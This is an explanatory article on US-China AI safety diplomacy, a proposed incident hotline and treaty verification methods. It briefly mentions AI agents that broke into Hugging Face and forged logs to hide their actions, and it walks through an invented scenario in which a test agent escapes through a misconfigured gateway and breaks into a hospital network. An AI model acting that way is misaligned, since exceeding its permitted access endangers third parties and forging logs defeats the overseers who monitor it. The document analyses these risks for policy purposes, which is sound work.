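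The two sides would have trouble reaching that certainty because they use the same words for different things. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat now at the research organisation GovAI, gave an example in the newsletter ChinaTalk before the September summit. In July, Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". Officials can use such words to mean protecting users, or protecting their country's technology industry and national security from foreigners. If a treaty required models to be "secure and controllable", China could claim to comply by replacing foreign chips and testing chatbots for political content, while American inspectors looking for safeguards against loss of control might find none.

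*Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, in the newsletter Geopolitechs, gives a first-hand account of this from Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from the two countries. Chinese participants mostly raised chip restrictions, model registration, content rules and copyright, while Americans wanted to discuss whether future models might deceive people or escape their control.

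The two sides may be starting to describe AI risks in more similar terms. In September, China published a third version of its AI safety framework, which covers autonomous agents, the cyber threat from powerful models and systems that might improve themselves. According to the Greek site Enikos, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia, a consultancy in Beijing, told the Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people might assume.

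Even if the two governments agreed on definitions, each would depend on the other's regulators to police their own country's companies. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party and have little power to hold a company to a limit that the leadership no longer wants. Local officials also have reasons to protect a company that brings investment and prestige. The party's control could also help a treaty, since companies would find it hard to defy a limit that Xi wanted. But American officials would then depend on Xi's continued support rather than on an independent regulator.

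They would also struggle to find a Chinese institution that could vouch for a model. In June 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described China's AI safety association, CnAISDA, as a coalition of existing institutions that represents the country abroad and advises the government. CnAISDA did not appear to be set up to test frontier models independently.

Chinese experts have similar doubts about the United States, which has no federal AI law. Geopolitechs reports that they worry Congress or a later administration could undo an agreement after China had made real concessions. They also fear that joint testing would let American intelligence study Chinese models. Inspectors might need access to training data and model weights (the trained parameters) to check whether a promise was being kept, but that access could also reveal a great deal that has nothing to do with safety.

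American grievances add to the distrust. On 8 September, the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens (the small units of text and other data that models process) from American models, possibly with the Chinese government's knowledge. Kimmel notes that critics of Beijing also point to its slow enforcement of earlier promises on trade and cyber security. This distrust need not prevent a treaty if each government can check the other's compliance well enough.

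### Whether a deal would be worth its price

Some Americans would oppose a treaty even if China could be trusted to keep it, because they think the United States is safer staying ahead. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who helped lead the American team in Geneva, urged the Senate Foreign Relations Committee to ensure that the United States and its allies keep "as large of a lead as possible". Anthropic made a similar case in a May 2026 paper that ThePrint reported on, warning that authoritarian governments could use powerful AI to repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale and change the balance of power between countries.

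A lead can also give a country time to be careful. Amodei argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese ones will overtake them, so democracies should keep the lead as large as they can. On this view, export controls also serve safety, because they give companies more time for testing. The United States can impose them without China's agreement, which a treaty would require.

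The American lead is fairly short. Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. This is partly because Chinese companies, as Kokotajlo said, piggyback on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help.

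That estimate matters because Bessent assumes that China would overtake the United States if American companies slowed down. If they kept each new model private for another six months of testing, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Limiting the computing power that American companies use for research would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. The article concludes that the United States may not need an agreement in order to regulate. If so, the case for a treaty is weaker for a short slowdown, but not for the decades-long halt that Scher and colleagues propose. Chinese companies can still make progress without American help, only more slowly.

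Another problem with relying on the lead is that nobody has said how large it must be before the United States can safely slow down. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian put this question to people in Washington who wanted stricter controls first and pacing later, and none had a clear answer. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development. Even when Chinese models are well behind, people can always point to some other Chinese advantage, such as electricity or engineering graduates.

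#### Talks as a way to stall

Some hawks object even to talks. They argue that China gives up very little in them and gains by drawing them out, because negotiations delay changes it doesn't want. Kimmel thinks both governments may have reasons to talk and do nothing, because talks let them announce a result at a difficult summit, look responsible and put off binding rules. Critics quoted in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* expect Beijing to use the talks mainly as a cover for complaints about export controls.

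Stalling would hurt the United States most if Washington held back its own measures during the talks. So far it hasn't, since the Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions again just before the Shenzhen summit. The risk would be greater in treaty negotiations, where China could demand a freeze on new controls as a condition of continuing.

People also disagree about whether an American lead makes China more willing to bargain. Bessent said in May that Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because America was ahead, according to TechCentral's *US, China to coordinate on AI threats* (2026). Kimmel points to nuclear weapons, where China seems to be racing for parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind. Both could be right if being behind makes China willing to talk but not to accept limits, which is roughly what happened in September.

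Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that Washington should tighten export controls to keep the largest lead it can, and that this would not prevent cooperation on safety. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, quote him as wanting talks "narrowly focused on AI safety issues" that leave export controls out. He wants those talks to aim for agreements that place some constraints on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". Such agreements would go further than an incident channel but fall short of a comprehensive treaty. VOA reported that, after the September summit, he told a panel that China was still close enough to believe it could catch up, which made cooperation harder, but that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks.

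### What former negotiators expect

To gauge how much people with experience of such talks expect from them, Kimmel polled seven former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people involved in Track II or AI safety work. Each rated twelve possible topics for an official US-China dialogue on AI safety from 1 to 5 for feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that the governments could make meaningful progress, and value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

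Both groups broadly agreed that the topics were valuable, but the former officials gave only two of them a feasibility above 50%. One was nuclear risk, where Biden and Xi had already reached an understanding. The other was using new AI models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and thought them more urgent.

When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics did best:

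- the risk that current or near-future models help someone build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- renewed talks on nuclear risk

Three of these concern dangers from terrorists or other outsiders, so neither government has to admit that its own conduct is the problem. None of the three would limit the speed of AI development.

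The poll is too small to settle much. If one of the seven officials changed a score from 2 to 5, the group's average would rise by more than 0.4 on a scale four points long. Kimmel recruited the officials from his own professional contacts and the other group from contacts and referrals, so neither is a random sample. The officials were all American, so the poll can't show what Chinese negotiators would accept. The difference between the groups may also reflect who joined them, since former officials remember talks that failed and people who give their time to unofficial dialogue presumably think it can work.

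Still, the officials were pessimistic even though Kimmel asked only about useful dialogue. A treaty would also require the two governments to agree on definitions, limits and inspections. Kimmel calls treaties "unlikely in the near term" and would start with a working group on one or two narrow topics.

### Exchange without bargaining

If the governments won't bargain, they can still tell each other what they are doing. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would make AI safer for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and the two would share warnings about new threats and ways to test for dangerous abilities. American researchers have more experience with the safety of frontier models. Chinese officials have spent four years building a system that registers and tests models, and Americans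 could learn from parts of it without copying its censorship.

Sharing tests carries a risk, because knowing how to test for a dangerous ability can help someone build it. Sheehan would accept a small risk of this kind. If a technique makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he thinks the United States should probably want even its adversaries to use it.

He also hopes that regular contact would make each government less likely to assume the worst. American officials can't just accept a Chinese colleague's assurance that Beijing takes a risk seriously, but after hours of technical discussion they can often tell whether the other side has thought hard about it. This could change how dangerous each government thinks racing is and what it expects its rival to do, without either having to promise anything.

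Sheehan opposes offering China chips in exchange for AI safeguards. He argues that a government that adopts safeguards only as a concession will probably implement them badly, and that the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials only want to discuss chips. He treats binding agreements as a possible bonus and admits that his approach "might well prove insufficient".

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, are stricter about keeping negotiation out of the talks. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they handle three risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and reliability failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Export controls, China's access to American models and pressure on China to abandon open-source models would stay off the agenda. The experts would work alongside officials senior enough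 to speak for their governments, to avoid another mismatch like the one in Geneva.

The two authors think McGuire's modest constraints are too ambitious for these talks because they would turn the exchange into something like arms control. They also reject trying to agree on red lines now, though they would allow it after a long period of building confidence. Their model is the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. They argue that each leader already supported human control, so the two sides negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement rather than the policy.

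That example also shows the limits of Sheehan's parallel tracks and MacCarthy and Schonander's exchange. Neither would produce restraint that a government would accept only if its rival did the same. The two countries may need nothing more if better testing is useful and takes little time or money. But if safety requires them to give up months of progress, they face the prisoner's dilemma again.

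### Whether "for now" could change

The best reply to these arguments is that the two countries' unwillingness now doesn't prove they could never agree a treaty. Few of these critics say that it's impossible. Sheehan writes that binding, enforceable agreements are "probably not possible right now", and Kimmel hopes that modest exchanges will lay a foundation for more ambitious arrangements.

Expert judgments of what Washington will accept have quickly become outdated. In May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal discussions with China on AI governance. By the end of September, the Trump administration had announced a formal dialogue. Mehta's description of opinion was fairly accurate, judging by the newspaper's account of how hands-off the administration had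 been, but Mythos was already changing that opinion.

There are older signs of interest in Beijing. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese leaders. At the World Economic Forum in 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition between countries over AI to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. He said China was ready to discuss robust rules with all countries under the United Nations. MIRI, which published the 2025 draft treaty, wants a treaty and chose its quotations accordingly. Ding also did not offer to limit Chinese AI training. But his government would find it awkward to reject every common rule after these remarks.

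Washington would also find a treaty more attractive if its lead shrank, although Beijing might then be less interested.

Agreeing to talk is much easier than agreeing to stop, though, and even the talks have moved slowly. In December, the South China Morning Post reported that Bessent and He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at the Shenzhen summit, and that the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. In the Plan A scenario, companies build superintelligence in 2030 if left alone. If that is roughly right, the two governments have three or four years to change their minds, negotiate limits and set up inspections. Their reluctance in 2026 matters much less if superintelligence is decades away.

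## The case for an incident channel

An incident channel could be useful long before the two governments agree on any limits, because it requires so little of them. A country that warns its rival about a runaway AI agent can keep training whatever models it likes. The rival only has to believe that the warning is worth checking, even if it doubts the sender's motives. The two sides also don't have to settle their dispute over chips first. Greer said that export controls were not part of the American proposal, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*.

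A warning could help mainly by preventing a mistake about what has happened. When an AI system from one country breaks into computers in the other, the victims may see where the traffic came from but not whether anyone ordered the break-in. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University have studied the military version of this problem. An AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave the other government only minutes to decide whether it was under attack, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

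Civilian systems raise the same difficulty. The researcher Christopher LaRoche argued in November that if AI agents from one country got into sensitive infrastructure in the other, neither government would have a clear way to show that it had not ordered an attack (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Bessent similarly said that month that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Standard, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

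After an accident, the country responsible usually wants its rival to know the truth, because otherwise it may face retaliation for an attack it never ordered. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each government gains by breaking its promise. Sheehan distinguishes trust in the other side's intentions, which he calls unrealistic and unnecessary, from confidence that the other side understands the technology and its risks. A warning mostly requires the second, because officials can't act on a warning they don't understand.

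But a warning does not prevent the accident. Supporters of a treaty worry most about an AI system that nobody can stop, and telling Beijing about such a system would not bring it back under control.

### Binding, official and public

The September agreement is informal only in the sense that neither government has to report anything. People who call such a channel "informal" may instead mean that it is unofficial or unpublicised, but both governments announced the agreement.

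The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial, or Track II, dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and it helped prepare the Geneva meeting, according to *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes a quieter kind of contact, in which three American researchers spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 discussing loss of control over AI with researchers, officials and companies. One of them brought a method for spotting early warning signs, adapted from intelligence work. Some of their most substantive conversations took place in hallways and over meals.

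Private citizens can also try out ideas that officials aren't ready to propose. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs a Track II channel, sounded out Chinese officials on American ideas before the September talks, according to Asianet Newsable's *US And China Reportedly Prepare For High-Stakes AI Safety Dialogue*.

None of these people could speak for a government in an emergency. A professor who phoned Beijing to say that Washington had not ordered an attack would have no authority to do so, and probably no way of knowing. Most of the detailed proposals are therefore for a non-binding arrangement that both governments formally recognise, with named offices and staff.

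### Three designs and a fourth proposal

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) uses two Cold War agreements as models. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after ordinary diplomatic messages proved too slow during the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet embassy had been sending its telegrams by Western Union messenger. In 1971 the two countries agreed to use the hotline for news of nuclear accidents and to warn each other of planned missile launches.

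Ruhl, who manages a philanthropic fund for reducing global catastrophic risks, would do the same for civilian and military AI, with either a new line or an explicit agreement to use the existing ones. He imagines an American drone that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. The US military might want to tell China's People's Liberation Army that the drone's actions are unintended. In his other example, China learns that an AI model built in a third country is accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. The two governments would then need to do more than exchange messages, and they might have only minutes to act together.

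He also suggests that each country could give notice of major training runs and new military AI systems. That would be a much bigger request than reporting a lost drone, because the rival would learn from notice of a training run what a company hopes to have in six months, while the loss of a drone has already happened in public view.

The channel is still compared to nuclear arrangements, as in the headline of *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which calls it "nuclear-hotline-style". But a hotline for leaders is a poor way to pass on server addresses, and later designs look more like an office that receives written messages around the clock.

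The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published the fullest set of principles after the Beijing summit. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh argue for a new channel because the people who answer the existing ones lack the expertise to judge an AI incident and have no shared definitions. Political disputes have also interrupted the existing channels, and a call on the Defense Telephone Link, which connects the two defence ministries, requires 48 hours' notice.

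The proposed channel would be bilateral, voluntary and run by civilian agencies. It would carry only technical facts about incidents, and a three-tier framework would govern when and how each side uses it. Staff would exchange routine messages in quiet periods so that they know the procedure before they need it. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise calls for the two governments to get into the habit of talking before a crisis.

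Elmgren and Koh would have the channel cover malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state groups, and would leave clearly hostile acts by either state to other channels. They expect some Americans to worry that China will demand concessions in return for taking part, and argue that the best protection is for both governments to feel equally exposed. They point out that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The plan shows that Chinese officials expect such incidents at home, but it doesn't show that they would tell Washington about them.

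In September the institute proposed something larger. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, give their standing dialogue four functions:

1. agree on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
2. share information routinely on risks, incidents and domestic rules
3. set up procedures for notifying each other of incidents
4. consult after an incident and review what happened

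The proposed incident channel would take its format from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), under which the US and Chinese militaries have met since 1998 to discuss safety at sea and in the air. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, company representatives and cyber security specialists. Existing defence channels would deal with military AI in the physical world, such as Ruhl's drone.

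The fourth function fills a gap in the earlier design. By comparing records after a false alarm, officials can find out why a message took nine hours to arrive, or why nobody understood it. But a dialogue with more functions also gives an angry government more to suspend. It would be safer for the office that handles urgent messages not to depend on the meetings, because Beijing could cancel them over Taiwan.

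In another proposal, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Hotline. Here's How to Build It*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, Lucy Luo argues for a hotline that corrects the shortcomings of earlier crisis channels and meets the demands of frontier AI. She had previously studied whether such a hotline was feasible, according to her Carnegie profile, *Lucy Luo*.

### What would count as an incident

Neither government has published a threshold for sending a notice. VOA asked the specialists Paul Triolo, Sisson and her Brookings colleague Kyle Chan what might prompt one. Khaama Press reported a threshold that Bessent had offered before the September summit, and Elmgren and Koh include a definition in their principles. These thresholds differ on whether an AI agent that has entered a hospital's network but has not yet disrupted anything would prompt a notice.

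| | What would prompt a notice | Agent in the hospital, no disruption yet |
|---|---|---|
| Triolo | An agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country | Yes |
| Chan | Serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital | No |
| Sisson | Either an accident or unexpected behaviour during AI research, or a deliberate attack using AI | Probably, as an accident |
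| Bessent | An incident that rises to the level of a national security threat | Depends on who decides |
| Elmgren and Koh | A sudden event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response | Probably not |

Chan's threshold would keep the number of calls low, but the message might arrive after the hospital had shut down, when officials in Beijing were already deciding how to respond. Triolo's would get the message there sooner, but if taken literally it would also produce many more messages, since an agent can try thousands of websites in a night. A workable compromise might be to report any unauthorised access to a hospital, power grid, bank or government system immediately, and leave lesser intrusions for the routine meetings.

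Sisson would also sort incidents by who needs to know. She told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, both countries' leaders should learn of it quickly.

Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes a possible arrangement in which each side would also warn of rogue AI agents it detected anywhere in the world. Such a warning would be less embarrassing to send, because the agent might come from neither country.

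### Who would sit at each end

Ideally, one agency would both understand an incident and have the authority to tell a rival about it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds no such agency in either country and calls this an "expertise-authority gap".

On the American side, Elmgren and Koh would pair the State Department with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The State Department already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, where a diplomat is director and a military officer is deputy. A diplomat and a CAISI official could divide the work the same way.

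CAISI is not a strong partner. It cannot order a company to do anything, and Asia Society reports that the White House forced out CAISI's new head in April 2026, after four days in the job, because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations. The National Security Agency has more influence and plenty of AI expertise, but China would have reason to doubt reassurances from an agency whose job includes breaking into foreign networks.

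For the Chinese side of the channel, Elmgren and Koh suggest pairing the Foreign Ministry with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the regulator that assesses models before release. The Foreign Ministry is the State Department's usual counterpart but lacks technical staff. The Cyberspace Administration has technical staff and is close to the leadership, so they also consider putting it in charge. It is both a party organ and a state body, and they would prefer to deal with it in its state role.

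In *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, written with the help of an AI model, Astra, Bill Bishop suggests putting Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng in charge of a broader dialogue that includes incident notification. Both men have the political weight that CAISI lacks, and they already negotiate with each other. But Bessent's staff is small, and a channel that depends on his interest in AI might not outlast him, just as the Geneva dialogue did not survive a change of administration.

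Jiang wants a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, because automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies, because Beijing often cuts military contacts first in a dispute. The governments could adopt both proposals, using the hotline for military incidents such as a stray drone and the civilian agencies for incidents that affect services such as hospitals.

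### The company route

The fastest warning might come from the company whose system caused the incident, since its engineers have the logs. Before the September talks, Washington floated asking American and Chinese AI laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, attributes this to one anonymous source, and neither government mentioned it when they announced the channel.

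Companies may still get a role. In October, officials were considering a standing body that would include researchers and industry, according to *미중, 선전 APEC계기 AI 협력 틀 구축 논의, 기술패권 경쟁 속 실무협의*, 최's Korean account of a South China Morning Post story.

American developers already have some practice sharing information. Their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, presented its own information sharing in slides for NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Two companies' security teams could send each other the addresses a rogue agent was using, or the name of a malicious file, within minutes and without involving diplomats.

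A company can't provide reassurance about its government. If a Chinese developer heard from OpenAI that an intrusion was an accident, officials in Beijing would still want to know whether an American agency was behind it. A Chinese company would also be unlikely to report a serious incident to a foreign competitor without official permission. The two industries are also on poor terms, and Washington meant to use the same talks to complain that Chinese companies were distilling American models.

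Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, wants the US government to draw on developers' expertise while staying aware of the companies' interests. It makes sense for companies to supply the technical details and for governments to vouch for what they themselves did or didn't order.

### An invented incident, hour by hour

Suppose a company in California is testing whether an AI agent can find flaws in a practice network. Somebody has misconfigured a gateway, so the agent can reach the internet. It finds a hospital in Chengdu that uses the same file-sharing software as the practice network, and breaks in at 10 p.m. on a Friday in summer. It is 1 a.m. on Saturday in Washington and 1 p.m. in Beijing. Suppose also that the incident channel is already working, with the hosts that Elmgren and Koh suggest.

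**Hour 2.** The hospital's technicians notice a new administrator account and traffic to an American data centre. The server that stores X-rays has slowed down, so they disconnect it, and doctors postpone some scans. The technicians call the local authorities, who alert Beijing. Nobody in China knows yet that the intruder is an AI agent.

**In hour 3**, an alarm goes off at the company. The engineer on call stops the agent, closes the gateway and saves the logs. This is the first place where the process could fail. The agents that broke into Hugging Face forged logs to hide what they were doing, and an agent that did the same here might run all weekend.

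**Hour 5.** The engineer finds the hospital's address in the logs, and the company has to decide whether to tell the government. Its lawyers would rather wait until Monday, because a report could help anyone who later sues. This is why Triolo wants domestic reporting rules before the two governments agree on a threshold. In this example the company calls CAISI at once.

Officials in Washington may share the lawyers' worry that sending a notice would admit fault. The two governments could agree in advance that a notice is not an admission of liability, and the notice could describe events without judging who was careless. Chinese state media could still blame the United States. But the hospital already has the American addresses in its own records, so staying silent would hide little and would look worse later. The objection is stronger when the other side has noticed nothing, and a voluntary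 channel cannot make a government report an incident it has decided to keep quiet about.

**Hour 7.** CAISI has checked the logs with the company's engineers, and the State Department has asked the intelligence agencies whether any of them was involved. The department sends the message at 8 a.m. Washington time.

| The message contains | The message leaves out |
|---|---|
| When the agent entered and when the company stopped it | The model's name and test scores |
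| The addresses it used and the server it entered | The agent's instructions, tools and training |
| The account it created and the files it is known to have changed | The code it used to break in |
| The name of the vulnerable software and advice to keep the server offline | How the flaw works |
| A statement that no US agency ordered the intrusion | Any judgment about who was negligent |
| What the company hasn't yet checked, a contact and the time of the next update | Other systems in the test |

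The intelligence agencies could cause delays here. They don't like to confirm or deny anything, and one of them might have its own interest in Chengdu. But without their answer, the State Department could only say that a company's agent was involved, which would leave Beijing's main question unanswered. Elmgren and Koh say the channel is not a venue for attribution, but that rule would have to allow a government to deny involvement in an incident.

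To avoid revealing too much, the company can judge each item in a notice by Sheehan's test, which favours exchanges that improve safety much more than capability. The account name lets the hospital lock the agent out, and a Chinese developer would learn almost nothing from it about how to build one. The break-in code would help the hospital a little more, but anyone who had it could attack every other user of the software. The company should instead send the code to the software's maker, who can fix the flaw.

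Singer draws similar limits for exchanges on testing, saying developers shouldn't share specialised knowledge in fields such as biology or explain how they get models to disclose sensitive data. Even a careful message reveals that an American agent can break into this kind of software, but the hospital could probably have inferred that from its logs. A report would give away far more if a model had misbehaved inside an American laboratory and affected nothing in China, and governments will probably keep most of those incidents to themselves. Triolo told VOA that whether the channel lasted would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

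The Foreign Ministry's duty officer in Beijing receives the message at 8 p.m. on Saturday. He might not understand it, or might wait for a superior's permission to pass it on. During a political crisis, he might have orders not to answer. War on the Rocks notes that Beijing does not seem to share the American view that a hotline message deserves a swift reply. But the ministry would at least have the message on Saturday. If Washington had asked at the same moment for a call on the Defense Telephone Link, the required 48 hours' notice would have run until Monday evening.

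**Hour 8.** The Cyberspace Administration's technicians compare the message with the hospital's records. The times, addresses and account name match. Their superiors ask whether the Americans attacked the hospital, got caught and called it an accident.

A notice can't rule that out, but it can change the odds. Suppose officials in Beijing put the chance of a deliberate attack at *a* before the message came. They think Washington would send a notice after a fraction *t* of real accidents, and a false one after a fraction *f* of deliberate attacks. Once they have the notice, the chance that it was an attack is

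*af* / (*af* + (1 − *a*)*t*).

If they initially see a 50% chance that the incident was an attack (*a*), and think Washington would send a notice after 80% of accidents (*t*) and 20% of attacks (*f*), a notice lowers the chance of an attack to 20%. If they think Washington would send a notice just as often after an attack as after an accident, *f* equals *t* and the chance stays at 50%.

Details that the hospital can check make false notices harder to use. A spy who listed every address and account would lose access to the network, and one who left some out might be found out. Suppose the details pass the hospital's checks for 90% of true notices but only 30% of false ones. If the details pass, the chance of an attack falls from 20% to about 8%. A state that had already taken what it wanted would lose little by being honest about how it got in, so the hospital should still keep its server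 offline and continue investigating.

**Hour 10.** Beijing acknowledges the message and asks whether the agent copied any patient records. The company doesn't know yet and promises an answer by the next morning. If it finds that the agent did copy them, Washington will have to send a more embarrassing message than the first.

The same calculation shows the effect of silence if lawyers stop a notice from being sent. Beijing could infer little from silence if there were no channel. With a channel, officials who expect a notice after 80% of accidents and 20% of attacks would raise their estimate of the chance that the incident was an attack from 50% to 80% if none arrived. A channel can therefore make an accident look more like an attack if the company responsible doesn't tell its own government in time.

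## Whether compliance with an AI treaty could be checked

Supporters and critics of a treaty first disagree about whether either government could catch the other cheating. Each country would have to give up something that its rival could secretly keep, so each would want evidence that the other was complying.

### What a treaty would have to make visible

A government could cheat by running undeclared chips in a secret data centre. It could also train a forbidden model on declared chips while claiming to use them only to answer customers' questions. It could show inspectors a harmless model and deploy a different one, or let its researchers continue work that the treaty bans.

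Some parts of an AI treaty would be much easier to check than others. Large data centres are hard to hide because they are big buildings that use a lot of electricity. A training run leaves traces in power use and network traffic, but outsiders have trouble distinguishing it from ordinary use of a model because both involve the same basic arithmetic. A better training method would be harder still to detect, since it might be known only to a few people and never written down.

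Most proposals for checking compliance start with the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight of these proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found a lot about watching known chips but less about finding hidden ones. They expect enforcement to break down first with hidden chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), one of two detailed surveys of the methods, rates dozens of them. Scher and Thiergart call a method's feasibility "high" if they know of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" if the method needs some invention that fewer than 200 experts could probably manage in a year. Aaron Scher also co-wrote the draft treaty.

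| Method | Feasibility | Time to design and introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Satellite pictures | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors who count chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Comparing power and network use with an approved pattern | High | Under 2 years |
| Locating chips by signal delay | High | 2–4 years |
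| Re-running samples of declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Secure processor that supervises each chip | Medium | 2–5 years |

In estimating these times, the two authors assume that governments try as hard as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of the ratings.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that had not yet been peer reviewed, describes six layers of checking. Three use hardware: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The paper concludes that governments could eventually be confident of catching violations, but that cheats could probably get around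 the hardware until researchers solve a long list of problems. It considers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

### Finding the chips

**Supply records** work well for new chips because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre.

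Chips that already exist are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had traced only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Epoch was looking for large sites and used public sources. A government that could demand sales records would find more, but Koopmanschap and Barten still expect roughly a million chips to remain unaccounted for.

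Cloud companies could report who rents their chips, much as banks report on their customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that this comparison doesn't hold for an organisation that keeps chips on its own premises, because it has no intermediary to report on it.

A chip could also prove roughly where it is. Servers at known places send it a signal and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its reply, because anyone who extracts the key can have another machine reply in its place. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using these timing checks, along with audits of cloud companies, to enforce American export controls, which would test the methods before a treaty depended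 on them.

**Satellite images** show data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for such a small building. At 1,000 chips, the coolers look like those on a hospital or hotel. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed the only four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their estimate of what satellites can find is based on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be better at finding data centres than this program.

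**Electricity records** have the same limit. A data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and cold stores. A site with 5,000 H100s uses about as much power as 5,500 American homes. Investigators would also need the local utility's help, which a government hiding the site could block.

### Watching what the chips do

**On-site inspection** is the most mature way to check declared chips. Inspectors can count the chips, install cameras, and watch the doors to make sure nobody removes any. They can also read the code the chips are running, which answers most questions but exposes a company's secrets. Scher and Thiergart argue that this sort of access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. If inspectors still can't tell what the chips are doing, the draft treaty requires the owner to switch them off. These measures don't work for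 chips in a building inspectors don't know about.

One promising method, which needs no access to code, is for inspectors to divide a data centre into groups of about 128 chips and let very little data pass between groups. A large training run makes thousands of chips exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot's answers are only text, so the chips could still serve customers but couldn't easily train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think existing network equipment could enforce these limits. However, the limits might also block permitted work with images or video, and better methods of training with little communication could get around them.

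Meters alone are easier to cheat. In an example from the same survey, training keeps chips busy 40% of the time and ordinary use keeps them busy 20% of the time. A government could make training look like ordinary use by slowing it until the chips were busy only 20% of the time. The run would take twice as long, but a determined government might accept that. Inspectors could make this harder by reading the code once, recording the power and network pattern of the approved work, and investigating any later departure from it.

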